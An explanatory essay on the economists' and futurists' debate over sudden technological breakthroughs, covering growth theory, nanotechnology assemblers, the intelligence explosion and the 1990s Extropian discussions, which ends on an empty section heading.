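# Are sudden technological breakthroughs plausible? The economists' debate

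## What counts as a sudden breakthrough

Economic growth is the rise in the value of the goods and services that people produce, adjusted for inflation. Economists measure that value as gross domestic product (GDP) for a country and gross world product for the planet. Most of them attribute long-run growth per person to better technology, which they define broadly to include better ways of running an office as well as machines and chemical processes. Since the 1980s some writers have expected a future technology to lift growth far above anything on record, within years or even days. Others expect the economy to absorb new technology at roughly its usual pace. Molecular manufacturing, or nanotechnology, was the first candidate for such a leap. In the 1990s the Extropians, a loose movement of futurists who hoped that technology would remove most limits on human life, took up the argument, and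 the economist Robin Hanson began to restate it in terms of growth theory. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the candidate that now gets most of the attention.

Much of the disagreement depends on what "sudden" means. The word can refer to four different claims, and evidence for one may not support another. The first is that one technology leaps above its own past trend, as when a new explosive is thousands of times stronger than the old ones. The second is that total output jumps once and then grows at its old rate. The third is that the growth rate rises to a new level and stays there. The fourth is that the growth rate keeps rising every year.

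The claim about a single technology is the easiest to measure. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical cases by a research group, defines a discontinuity by how many years ahead of the past trend the progress arrived. Suppose a machine's performance stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything longer large. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in the energy released per unit of weight. The group found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, though its evidence on costs was weak. The size of a jump therefore depends on what is measured, and the measure that impresses engineers may not be the one that matters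 to buyers.

### Level effects and growth effects

Economists distinguish between a level effect, which is a one-time gain in an economy's productivity, and a growth effect, which is a lasting change in its growth rate. An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles in 35 years. (The doubling time is roughly 70 divided by the yearly percentage.) If an invention makes that economy 20% more productive once and for all, and growth then continues at 2%, the economy ends the 35 years at 2.4 times its starting size. If the invention instead raises growth to 4% a year, the economy ends at about four times its starting size, and the gap between the two cases keeps widening for as long as the higher rate lasts.

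A level effect can be indistinguishable from a growth effect while it is happening. If the 20% gain comes over ten years, growth runs at nearly 4% for that decade, then falls back to 2%.

In the 1950s Robert Solow explained why so many improvements end as level effects, in work that later won him the Nobel prize in economics. His model has two main inputs, labour and capital, where capital means the equipment and buildings used to produce other things. Capital has diminishing returns. If the number of workers and the state of technology stay fixed, each further machine adds less output than the one before, because the workers are already busy running the machines they have. In his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After*, Solow (1987) explained that a country that permanently saves and invests more will grow faster for a while and end up richer than it would have been, but its growth rate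 will then return to the pace set by technological progress. In a common textbook version of the model, with capital earning a third of national income, a rise in the saving rate from 20% to 30% eventually leaves output about 22% above its old path, but growing at the same rate as before.

Diminishing returns depend in turn on how easily one input can replace another. An extra lathe that needs an operator is of little use once every operator is busy, whereas a machine that needs no one can add output however many like it already exist. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits what the economy can produce. Much of the argument about AI and growth is about whether machines will continue to need workers.

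Published forecasts about AI include both kinds of effect. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) presents several of them together. The bank Goldman Sachs expects widespread adoption of AI to raise yearly world output by about 7% over ten years. By itself, this is a level effect, which adds about 0.7 percentage points to yearly growth over that period. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks growth of 30% a year or more is possible by the end of the decade. Both effects would be large, but Aschenbrenner's forecast is about the growth rate itself.

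### Growth that speeds up

Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential, and its doubling time stays the same. Under hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If an economy starts out growing at 2% a year and its growth rate rises in proportion to its output, the first doubling takes 25 years, the second twelve and a half, and the third a little over six. Because the doubling times keep halving, they add up to 50 years, at which point the formula gives infinite output.

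| What happens to an economy that grows at 2% | Size after 35 years (start = 1) | Size after 45 years | Growth rate in year 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2% |
| One-time gain of 20% | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2% |
| Growth rises to 4% and stays there | 3.9 | 5.8 | 4% |
| Growth rate rises in step with output | 3.3 | 10 | 20% |

After 35 years the accelerating economy is still smaller than the one growing at a steady 4%, but ten years later it is far larger. Hyperbolic growth can look ordinary for most of its course, which is one reason people who expect it are not much troubled by a history of steady growth.

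The best-known example concerns population rather than output. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, assumed that a larger human population cooperates better, and so keeps more of its members alive and grows faster per head. They fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates of world population going back to the time of Christ. Their formula was N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.99, where N is the population and τ is the number of years left before a critical date. They put that date near the end of 2026, give or take five and a half years, and the article's title gave it as Friday, 13 November. Each doubling of the population uses up about half of the remaining time. The curve fitted the estimates well, with a typical error of around 7%. But birth rates fell, and according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), population dropped below the curve from about 1993. The formula gives some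 47 billion people for the start of 2023, when about eight billion were alive.

The physicist Victor Yakovenko has since revisited the question in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, using data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He finds that population at first grew exponentially, though very slowly, and began to grow hyperbolically only around 1700. So the hyperbolic pattern was real for a time, but its close fit over centuries did not guarantee that it would hold for the next fifty years.

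Economists use the term economic singularity for growth that keeps accelerating, and in the strict version output becomes infinite at a finite date. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models such a singularity, which arises once machines that learn from data combine with the accumulation of capital. Nobody expects output to become infinite, so the date marks the point by which something the model leaves out, such as land, energy or a change in how people behave, must have begun to limit growth.

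Whether growth is steady or accelerating depends on how strongly existing technology helps produce further discoveries. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, state the condition with research effort held fixed. If a 1% increase in the level of technology raises the flow of new improvements by less than 1%, the growth rate falls as technology advances. If the flow rises by more than 1%, growth accelerates. Growth is exponential only if the flow rises by exactly 1%. The strength of this feedback can also change over time, so an acceleration may be temporary, ending when some other input runs short.

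This makes the steadiness of modern growth look rather odd. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that income per head in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900. His preferred explanation is that ideas have become harder to find, but the number of people looking for them has grown fast enough to make up for it. If that is right, growth could rise above or fall below that rate.

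The same report defines explosive growth as growth of world output above 30% a year, roughly ten times the recent rate. At 30%, the world economy would double in a little over two and a half years and grow nearly ten-thousandfold in 35. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, tighten the definition by requiring that output exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a disaster does not count. The threshold is a convention, and more than one kind of change could cross it. Growth could settle at 30%, which would be a growth effect, or pass 30% while accelerating along a hyperbolic path. A level effect would also qualify for a time if it were big and quick enough. For example, automation that tripled output in four years at a steady rate would raise it by more than 30% a year.

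Growth can also be very fast without a discontinuity. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, expects AI that can bring about 50% yearly growth to arrive before AI that can bring about 100%, probably with some years in between. Anyone used to 3% growth would call that sudden, even though it could happen without a jump at any step.

The choice of trend also matters for single technologies. The steamship *Great Eastern* was far larger than any other ship when it was launched in the 1850s. AI Impacts compared it with the record of British warships and found a discontinuity of around 400 years, assuming that ship size had been growing exponentially. Assuming a hyperbolic trend, which also fits the warships, the discontinuity was only 11 to 13 years.

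### Incremental and drastic innovation

Economists have their own terms for large inventions. According to the publisher's description of *General Purpose Technologies and Economic Growth*, edited by Elhanan Helpman (1998), most economists had viewed technological progress as incremental, an accumulation of small improvements. A few had studied drastic innovations, "those that introduce a discontinuity". Hanson listed this description first among his examples in *The Economics of Science Fiction*, a web page urging economists to analyse the technologies that futurists write about. "Discontinuity" has a looser meaning in that description than in the measure by years of progress. It means an invention that opens a new line of development, whether or not any trend line jumps on the day it appears.

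The drastic innovations in Helpman's volume are general purpose technologies, which could affect the entire economy, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) introduced the term and set three conditions. Many other industries use the technology as an input, it has much room for improvement, and its improvement makes research in those industries more productive. The last condition matters most for growth. For example, a better electric motor saves power and also gives manufacturers a reason to redesign their factories.

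But redesigning factories takes time. *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (1998), a chapter of the same volume, models an economy whose industries adopt a general purpose technology one after another. Each adoption starts a cycle in which firms first divert effort into developing the parts and methods the technology needs, and the gains come later. Sustained growth comes at the end of the sequence. An invention can therefore be drastic by engineering standards and still raise measured output gradually over decades.

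The American record fits this pattern. Wynne and Derr's article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, charts output per person from 1870 to 2024. It shows a steady climb, which Moneywise puts at about 1.9% a year. Electrification, the internal combustion engine and the computer all came in those years, and none of them shifted output from this trend for long. The chart cannot show what would have happened without them. Such technologies may do little for the growth rate, or growth might have faded without a continuing supply of new ones.

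### The positions in the debate

The technologists of the 1980s and 1990s believed that a machine able to copy or improve itself would transform the economy within a few years. Economically minded critics in the Extropian debates answered that such a machine would still have to repay its cost and depend on the rest of the economy for what it could not make. Hanson argued in 1998 that a new technology could bring on much faster growth early only if it raised the return on almost every kind of investment. In another 1998 paper, he described economic history as a series of eras of exponential growth and suggested that the next might begin within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years.

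Davidson considers explosive growth plausible, though far from certain, once machines can do nearly all the work that people do, as do Erdil and Besiroglu. The opposing view is that rapid progress in some tasks cannot sustain growth while other essential tasks lag behind, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls the Baumol effect. A separate dispute is whether a single invention or firm could get far ahead of all others even if total output hardly changed. The newest position is that AI systems could speed up AI research without limit. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that this feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but it appears to be getting stronger.

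## The technologists' case for a sudden transition

It is easier to argue that a technology will bring great change than that it will do so suddenly. In his foreword to Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that brought nanotechnology to the general public, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote that fifty years could now bring more change than everything since near-medieval times. Five centuries of change in fifty years is about ten times the usual pace, but people would still have most of a working life to adjust. Drexler expected parts of the change to be far more abrupt, as did several writers on artificial intelligence. New technology usually takes decades to have its full effect, because people have to build the equipment, design products for it and think of improvements. Each of these writers had a reason to believe at least one of these delays would nearly vanish.

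### Assemblers and design-ahead

Drexler, an engineer trained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed an "assembler", a machine smaller than a living cell that would build objects by placing molecules one at a time. Ribosomes do something similar in cells, where they build proteins by following instructions copied from genes. Drexler took them as proof that molecular machinery can work, and argued that engineers could eventually build a version that handled a much wider range of materials. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle's survey of the field, points out that Drexler also wrote that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist".

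An assembler could build another assembler. In Drexler's example, each one takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, to copy itself. The copies then make copies, so the number doubles every 17 minutes and passes 68 billion after ten hours. In less than a day the assemblers would weigh a ton. At the same rate, they would need only about eight more hours to reach a billion tons, though they would run out of raw material or energy well before then.

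This growth is only exponential, but it is sudden because assemblers double so quickly, whereas an economy growing by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. In Solow's growth model, the assembler is capital that produces more capital without a worker, so diminishing returns do not set in until something else runs short. The argument depends on assemblers being able to make nearly everything they need. If they could make 95% of their own parts but had to buy the rest from ordinary factories, they could multiply only as fast as those factories could supply them.

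Copying would provide the machines, but someone would still have to work out what to make with them. Factory owners spent decades learning how to lay out a plant around electric motors, and they could hardly begin until they had motors to experiment with. Drexler thought molecular engineers could start early, because physicists already understand how atoms bond. An engineer with a good enough computer could design a molecular machine and test it in simulation years before anyone had the tools to build it. He called this design-ahead, and it would mean that designs were ready when the first assembler worked.

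Design-ahead would turn a gradual accumulation of knowledge into a jump in what people can produce. If engineers had spent twenty years designing products before the breakthrough, those products would arrive almost together, and the longer the assembler took to perfect, the larger the jump would be. This only works if simulation can replace most of the usual trial and error. Engineers rarely get a complicated machine right without building prototypes, and the machines Drexler had in mind would be among the most complicated ever made. He expected AI to help with this too. Assemblers could build computers so small and fast that an automated engineer might think a million times faster than a person and finish a year of design work in about thirty seconds.

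Nobody has yet built an assembler of this kind. In a letter for the anniversary edition of his book, Drexler wrote that molecular manufacturing had been taboo in the United States for a decade, and he blamed a misreading of what he had said about self-copying machines. A review of his later book *Radical Abundance* (2013) on the website Fourmilab recalls the earlier popular speculation, from assemblers that would mine the asteroids to "grey goo", a runaway mass of replicators. By 2013 Drexler was writing about small factories that put products together from molecular parts, and he still thought that change could be swift once it began. His reason was much the same as before, since a factory that can make the parts for another factory can also multiply quickly.

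### From Good's intelligence explosion to Vinge's singularity

The British statistician I. J. Good made a similar argument about thinking machines two decades before *Engines of Creation*. In a 1965 article, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could improve on itself in turn. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

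Good's reasoning implies that machines would keep improving, but not how quickly. If each generation of machines took ten years to design its successor, and each was 10% better than the last, that would be recursive self-improvement, but far slower than the progress computers were already making. An explosion requires improvements that either grow larger or come at shorter and shorter intervals.

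Vernor Vinge, a San Diego State University mathematician and science fiction writer, gave a reason why the intervals would shorten. He began speaking about the idea in the 1980s and set it out in *Technological Singularity* (1993). Animals adapt by natural selection, in which a new design is tested by whether the creatures that have it live or die. People can imagine the result of an action without carrying it out, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than evolution does. Vinge thought that machines able to run such simulations faster than a human brain would bring a similar speed-up. Once they existed, he wrote, changes that people had expected to take a million years might come within a century, and the transition itself might take a month or two, or even a day or two.

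In 1993, Vernor Vinge expected the technical means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it was created before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come from AI, computer networks that became intelligent as a whole, closer links between people and computers, or biology.

Vinge's transition is sudden because he assumes that progress moves at the speed of thought. This is plausible for mathematics and programming, where nearly all the work is thinking. It is harder to accept for a new medicine, since a trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however quickly someone can analyse the results. If thinking takes up nine years of a ten-year project and waiting for experiments takes the tenth, even infinitely fast thought makes the project only ten times faster. Vinge answered that good simulations would replace many of the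 experiments, much as human imagination had replaced much of the trial and error of evolution.

Vinge took the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics, where it means a point at which a simple model breaks down. He was not the first to apply it to technology. He quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's recollection of a 1950s conversation in which John von Neumann said that accelerating progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, whereas he himself meant the creation of minds greater than ours. He also said that he did not expect anything to become infinite. His singularity therefore differs from the economic singularity of growth theory and does not require output to follow any particular path.

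### The Extropians and the discussion of 1998

Economists and technologists discussed these ideas with each other largely because of the Extropians. The philosopher Max More and the lawyer Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, started the magazine *Extropy* in California in 1988. They used the word "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. Their readers were mostly enthusiasts for free markets, and many of them argued on an email list that attracted programmers, scientists and science fiction writers.

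In 1998 Hanson tried to get this circle to examine Vinge's idea critically. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* reports that he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Vinge replied, and everyone then joined an open discussion on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September. Good, Drexler and the economists Hal Varian and Brad DeLong were invited, but none was among the 13. Hanson was therefore almost alone in bringing growth economics to the discussion.

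Hanson published a selection of fifteen posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), in which Vinge divides the possible futures into a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff and no recognisable singularity at all. A hard takeoff is a transition to superhuman intelligence within days to months, and a soft takeoff is one that takes years or decades. Vinge also ranked his scenarios by likelihood, while warning that it was foolish to bet:

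1. A very hard takeoff, starting from computing that consists of many small processes spread over a network.
2. No singularity, because programmers never learn to manage the complexity of very large software.
3. Two slower routes, which he considered equally likely. In one, people become more intelligent by working more closely with computers. In the other, which he called Metaman after a book by Gregory Stock, humanity and its machines gradually merge into something like a single organism.

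Vinge put outright failure ahead of the gradual routes. He suggested a mechanism for it, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", in which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years.) Each tenfold increase in power then adds the same fixed amount of effectiveness, so hardware that improves exponentially produces software that improves only linearly. Vinge offered this as the explanation people might give in 2050 if nothing dramatic had happened, without claiming that it was true.

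Vinge also said he would bet on failure if programmers kept trying to specify everything their systems did, but would expect a singularity if they turned to methods closer to biology and accepted systems whose behaviour they could not fully predict. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks that developers train on data instead of writing out rule by rule, which is close to what he described. This makes failure look less likely, but it is not evidence that the takeoff will be hard. Vinge hoped for a soft takeoff because he thought it would be much safer.

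The programmer Hal Finney argued for a rapid transition by comparing the total computing power of machines with that of human brains. If the machines' share kept growing at the same rate, they would do most of the world's thinking within a few decades, and soon afterwards thousands or millions of times more than people did. If their software were as good as human methods of solving problems, the world's problem-solving ability might grow in proportion. Finney was less sure that economic output would keep pace, because new ideas could leave the laboratories far faster than society could absorb them, with some people pushing ahead while others held back. Technology would then advance suddenly without an equal increase in economic growth.

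Hanson replied that even if the economy grew as fast as computing power, it would double only about every two years, and he doubted that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. Doubling every two years means growth of about 41% a year, well above the 30% that economists now call explosive. The participants in 1998 were therefore arguing about much faster growth than most later growth models describe. Hanson also complained that Vinge held dramatic opinions about the speed of the transition but was unwilling to defend them, and he said much the same of Drexler. He wrote that the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenage programmer.

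### Yudkowsky's seed AI

The argument Hanson had in mind starts with computers that improve computers. Suppose researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and the researchers are programs running on those computers. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, then three months, and the tenth takes about a day and a half. The doubling times add up to four years, so the formula gives infinite speed after four years.

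The growth here is hyperbolic. If computers become 1% faster, the researchers finish a doubling in about 1% less time, and each doubling adds about 1% more speed than before. The speed gained per year therefore rises by about 2%, and any rise above 1% is enough for growth to accelerate. This assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought. Hanson replied that design problems get harder as the easy gains run out.

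In the September discussion, Yudkowsky described the calculation as an illustration of positive feedback rather than defending it as a forecast, and said that nothing justified an endless series of doublings. But he also called it pessimistic, because it assumed the researchers would become faster but no cleverer. His real argument was about what would happen if they also became cleverer.

Yudkowsky's *Singularity Analysis* (1998) describes a "seed AI", a program that can understand and rewrite its own code. It can start out less intelligent than a person. Yudkowsky described its progress with three quantities: its intelligence, the computing power available to it, and its efficiency, which is the intelligence it gets from a given amount of computing power. Computing power is fixed in the short run, but a more intelligent program is better at improving its own code, which makes it more efficient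 and therefore more intelligent again.

Whether this loop takes off depends on how much each gain in intelligence contributes to the next. If each gain leads to another half as large, an initial improvement of one unit adds up to two units and the process stops. If each further gain is nine-tenths as large, the total is ten units. If each is at least as large as the one before, the total keeps growing until some other obstacle appears. Yudkowsky called this threshold the Transcend Point. A program could therefore make disappointing progress for years and then, after a modest improvement in its design, begin to advance without further help. Since the hardware stays the same, this is an early version of what researchers now call a software intelligence explosion.

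Yudkowsky expected the main obstacle to be architecture, the design that determines what a program's parts do and how they work together. A program that does not understand its own architecture can only tune the parts it already has. His example was EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could revise its own rules of thumb but could not equip itself for new subjects. A program that did understand its architecture could give itself new abilities. He guessed that architecture would be the last serious obstacle, and that progress would stall there before a "sharp snap upwards" carried the program past human ability without a pause.

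Unused computing power would make the snap larger. Suppose the first crude seed AI needs a hundred times the computing power of a human brain to function. If it then learns to use that power as efficiently as a brain does, it needs only 1% of the machine to maintain its original level of intelligence, and the rest is free for further improvement. Computing power would have accumulated before the necessary software existed, much as Drexler expected product designs to accumulate before the first assembler was built. In both cases the change is sudden because everything else is already in place when the last component arrives.

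Hanson described this as a theory of "a few big wins". He himself thought that intelligence depends on a great many small insights, which take years to collect. A single project could find a few large insights in a short time, whereas thousands of small ones would probably come gradually and from many places. Yudkowsky was confident about the large insights. He thought he could build an AI of more than human ability within five years if he had a computer as powerful as a human brain and a team on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and that the singularity would follow between one hour and one year later.

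Yudkowsky was less confident about the mechanism than about these dates. More had objected that human-level AI would not quickly lead to anything much greater, since humans already have that level of intelligence and have not managed to redesign their own minds. Yudkowsky called this the best objection he had seen and conceded several times that More could be right, since all people have roughly similar intelligence, which could mean that progress tends to stop at about that level. He countered that people have never had a real chance to improve themselves in this way, because their brains are a product of evolution and they cannot rewrite their own neurons. He allowed that an unlucky combination of intelligence, efficiency and power might keep a seed AI near the human level for years, though he did not think it would be more than ten.

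Developers instead built the AI systems that have since come closest to human ability by training them on very large amounts of data with more and more computing power, and the systems improved over years. This counts against the idea that a small program would jump from below human ability to far above it. It does not settle what happens once AI systems can do most of the work of improving AI, when the feedback would be strongest.

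### Bostrom's three claims

Nick Bostrom, then a doctoral student in philosophy at the London School of Economics, complained that people used "singularity" for at least three separate claims. Verticality is the claim that technological progress will become so fast that its graph looks almost vertical. Superintelligence is the claim that someone will create minds greater than human ones. Unpredictability is the claim that nobody can foresee what comes afterwards. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but each could be true without the others. For example, superintelligence might speed up progress only moderately, or progress might become extremely fast and still follow familiar economic principles.

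Only verticality is a claim about suddenness. Vinge accepted the distinction and called verticality a plausible side effect of superintelligence, not part of his definition. Unpredictability would make it pointless to estimate growth rates after the transition, but Bostrom thought the claim of unpredictability was much too strong. If several independent powers were competing, he expected economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour, however intelligent they were.

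He also used the distinction to compare nanotechnology with AI. He expected nanotechnology alone to bring very fast progress by present standards, but not a singularity. Complex machines and medical instruments would be enormously difficult to design, and nanotechnology would probably not produce most goods for several years. Vinge agreed, and thought progress might even level off as designs became too complicated for human engineers. Both men were in effect rejecting design-ahead as a sufficient reason for a sudden change. They accepted that assemblers could remove the delay in building things, but doubted that people could design things fast enough to keep up.

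Bostrom thought that superintelligence might bring a more limited singularity even without nanotechnology. Important features of the world could be very different within a short time, but the Earth would not become a giant computer within days. He also thought that either technology would probably lead to the other fairly soon, since a superintelligence could work out how to build assemblers, and assemblers could build the hardware for a superintelligence.

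The fastest scenarios therefore require both nanotechnology that can quickly transform the physical world and the ability to program very fast computers. Yudkowsky acknowledged this when he estimated that the transition would take between an hour and a year. He wrote that he had only an amateur's knowledge of nanotechnology and relied on Drexler's assurance that machines could transform the physical world so quickly. He offered to reassure Drexler in turn if Drexler doubted that anyone could program such fast computers.

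## The economic objections raised in the Extropian debates

Drexler, Vinge and Yudkowsky each described how one source of delay might disappear, and their critics asked about the delays that would remain. The most persistent critic was Robin Hanson, who was a doctoral student in social science at the California Institute of Technology when he began arguing with Drexler and an assistant professor of economics by 2000. Max More, a philosopher, made several of the same objections.

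In 1994 *Extropy* magazine printed an email debate between Drexler, Hanson and others about "nanarchy", the idea that automated police and defence systems built with nanotechnology could keep order. The idea appeals most to people who expect a sudden transition. If the first group with working assemblers could overpower everyone else within days, the defences would have to be ready beforehand, and ordinary politics might be too slow to control them. Hanson writes in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts* that he doubted the transition would be as sudden as Drexler feared, and that he disliked the prospect of solving political problems by creating robots to rule over everyone.

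### The 1996 argument about nearly free factories

In September 1996, Lyle Burkhead (1996) gave the Extropians list a more detailed argument, in *The Singularity and Nanotechnology*, that molecular manufacturing would not make goods free. He argued that even water from a public fountain costs something, because a city has to build and maintain the reservoirs and pipes. He expected factories to remain expensive, with specialised staff and investors who wanted their money back. He also doubted that a small machine could make everything. Such a "genie machine" would have to do about a hundred million different jobs, which he thought was possible for an economy the size of Japan's but not for one as small as Norway's. Hanson (1999) later made a wider argument on similar grounds in *Dreams of Autarky*, writing that the worldwide division of labour had made people rich and that they were unlikely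 to give it up soon.

Rich Artym (1996) replied in the same thread that Burkhead had missed the main point. He argued that nanotechnology would make the means of production cheap as well as the products, since an assembler could build another assembler. People depend on factories because modern goods take immense resources to make, even when the raw materials cost little. In his view, that dependence would end once a usable design was in the public domain, and today's markets and companies would lose their reason to exist.

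Dan Clemmensen, another member of the list, similarly concluded that anyone with a design, some matter and some energy could make whatever they needed and drop out of the world economy, which would collapse before a new one could form. Hanson answered that companies also have to invent products, retool for them and market them. He added that people who dropped out, as anyone can already do by going to live in the mountains, might be comfortable by today's standards but still poor compared with those who stayed. He also asked why the change would be "that fast."

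Clemmensen (1996) asked in return what would slow it down. He argued that an assembler would build the tools it needed, people would swap designs as cooks swap recipes, and better nanotechnology would help build still better nanotechnology. The only limit he could think of was the economic disruption itself.

Hanson replied the next day that feedback implies change, but not necessarily fast change. A savings account that pays 1% a year, for example, is also a feedback mechanism. People would still have to imagine, design, test, adjust and market each product, and molecular machines would be very hard to design. He thought Clemmensen was confusing two periods. Good free designs might eventually be common, but by then much else would have changed too. He also estimated from memory that production, including the labour to run it, made up only about 15% of American GDP.

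Artym then went through Hanson's list of costs. He wrote that software would do the retooling, and that hardly anyone would need to invent anything, because people mostly want the same things as their neighbours. He also said marketing would fade along with the commercial factories that pay for it. Hanson called these "baldface claims" and declined to continue. Artym replied that free means of production would obviously remove the trade on which the economy depends. Burkhead, like Hanson, complained that Artym kept asserting his thesis without demonstrating it, and Artym said he did not intend to try to convert him.

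Artym's point about invention weakens his own case. If assemblers mainly made cheap copies of things people already had, they would produce a large one-time saving (a level effect), but lasting faster growth would require a continuing supply of new designs. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish student who later became a well-known futurist, similarly pointed out that an assembler could easily build an identical assembler, but that building a better one, or one suited to the bloodstream instead of a factory, would take work and expertise (Sandberg 1996). The number of machines could therefore double very quickly while their quality improved slowly.

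Peter McCluskey, another participant, doubted that the first assemblers would be general-purpose machines. He argued that the first computers could not run modern programming languages, and that engineers would need much trial and error to learn which molecular structures are stable. Artym thought assemblers would make that trial and error almost instantaneous, since they could build huge numbers of arrangements and see which held together. Clemmensen added that the first computer was of no use in building the second, whereas the first assembler would help to build its successor. This answer is better than Artym's earlier ones because it explains why each round of improvement might take less time. But it works best for questions that an assembler can settle by itself, such as whether a molecule holds together. Testing whether a new building material survives twenty winters would still take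 twenty years.

In *One NanoDream, Deconstructed*, dated 29 September, Hanson (1996) listed what would have to be true for most people to live off their own land with free designs. They would need a device that could break down ordinary material, scan objects atom by atom, work out how to build them, and repair or replace itself. It would also have to fit in a house and copy itself in less than a year. Public designs would need to be nearly as good as private ones, and local production nearly as efficient as specialised production elsewhere. Governments would have to protect property in land cheaply but not enforce copyright. Hanson had little doubt that such a device would eventually be possible, but he asked how likely it was that all the other conditions would also hold.

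He gave no probabilities. Eight independent conditions, each with an 80% chance of holding, would all hold only about 17% of the time. But the conditions are not really independent, because a machine that could do one of these things could probably do several others.

How sudden the breakthrough would be depends mostly on how long it takes to copy the device. One device becomes more than eight billion after 33 doublings. This takes about nine hours if each doubling takes 1,000 seconds, as in Drexler's example, and 33 years if each takes a year, the upper limit in Hanson's list. Thirty-three years would be quick for such a powerful technology, but companies and governments would have time to respond.

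Artym rejected most of the list, arguing for example that nobody could enforce copyright on such devices. Hanson answered that some forms of nanotechnology would arrive before others, and that the device in his list might not be among the first. The two sides were partly using "nanotechnology" to mean different things. In a later exchange with John Clark, who also expected a sudden transition, Hanson (2000) said he used the word to mean factories that work with atomic precision, which people would still have to learn to use. Clark used it to mean machines that could make almost anything, anywhere, for almost nothing.

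Michael Wiik (1996) suggested testing the argument against the web, which had already made publishing cheap, with worldwide distribution, and so might show what happens when the means of production are nearly free. Artym thought that the comparison failed on closer examination. The web later made copying text and music almost free, which ruined some businesses. But people still had to write the text and record the music, and trade continued.

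### How much free manufacturing would be worth

Hanson's remark about the 15% share contains his most important economic objection, though he did not develop it at the time. He returned to it in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), writing that even radical nanotechnology would only lower the cost of capital for manufacturing, which by then made up less than 10% of American GDP.

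Suppose manufacturing uses 10% of the economy's workers and equipment, and then becomes completely free. The workers and equipment can move to other industries, which then have 100 units of resources instead of 90. If people want goods and services in the same proportions as before, total output rises by 100/90, or about 11%. This is a one-time increase in the level of output. Spread over ten years, it would add about one percentage point to yearly growth. Even if it all happened in one year, an economy that normally grows by 2% would grow by about 13%, less than half the rate that now counts as explosive.

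The gain is larger if people buy many more goods as prices fall. Suppose they spend a tenth of their income on manufactured goods, however cheap the goods become. A thousandfold fall in the cost of manufacturing would then double real income, since 1,000 to the power of 0.1 is about 2. That would be a huge improvement in living standards, but a one-time change.

Artym's argument about the means of production does not by itself remove this limit, because much of a factory's cost is the cost of manufactured machines. Hospitals and farms would also use more equipment if it became nearly free, but diminishing returns would set in once their workers had all the machines they could use.

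A more serious problem with Hanson's size argument is that an industry's present share of the economy limits the gain from making its existing products more cheaply, but is a poor guide to the value of new ones. Computers were a tiny part of the economy in 1950. If assemblers could build computers able to do most human work, they would affect wages, which Hanson put at about two-thirds of income in rich countries. He also thought the next great rise in growth would come from machines that replace human labour. His argument is therefore much weaker against nanotechnology that leads to human-level AI than against nanotechnology that only improves manufacturing.

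Hanson also came to describe more precisely when nanotechnology could have a sudden effect. In 2003 he prepared a paper for a workshop that followed one held by the National Science Foundation, an American government agency. According to Hanson (2003), in *Social Implications of Nanotech*, the organisers had invited him after he complained about the report from the earlier one. The paper, *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, starts with manufacturing that can put some atoms in chosen places and adds one assumption at a time:

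1. Manufacturers can work with atomic precision.
2. General-purpose plants replace most specialised ones, as general computers replaced most special-purpose signal processors.
3. Small plants in or near people's homes take over most manufacturing.
4. The plants become so cheap that they usually stand idle, as most home computers do.
5. A plant can copy itself in much less than a year.

In the fourth scenario, the main costs would be design, marketing and regulation, as they already are for software and music. Hanson listed much the same costs in 1996, and they would still matter if production cost almost nothing.

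Only the fifth scenario led Hanson to expect a sudden change. He accepted that self-copying could give the first company or army to manage it "a large and sudden" cost advantage. The advantage would be smaller if earlier plants had already made most goods cheap. How suddenly it came would depend on how quickly the plants copied themselves, how far ahead the first group was, and whether it had designs ready to use. Hanson considered the milder scenarios more likely, but he had conceded that Drexler's combination of rapid copying and ready-made designs could produce a real jump.

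### Hanson's 2013 critique of Drexler

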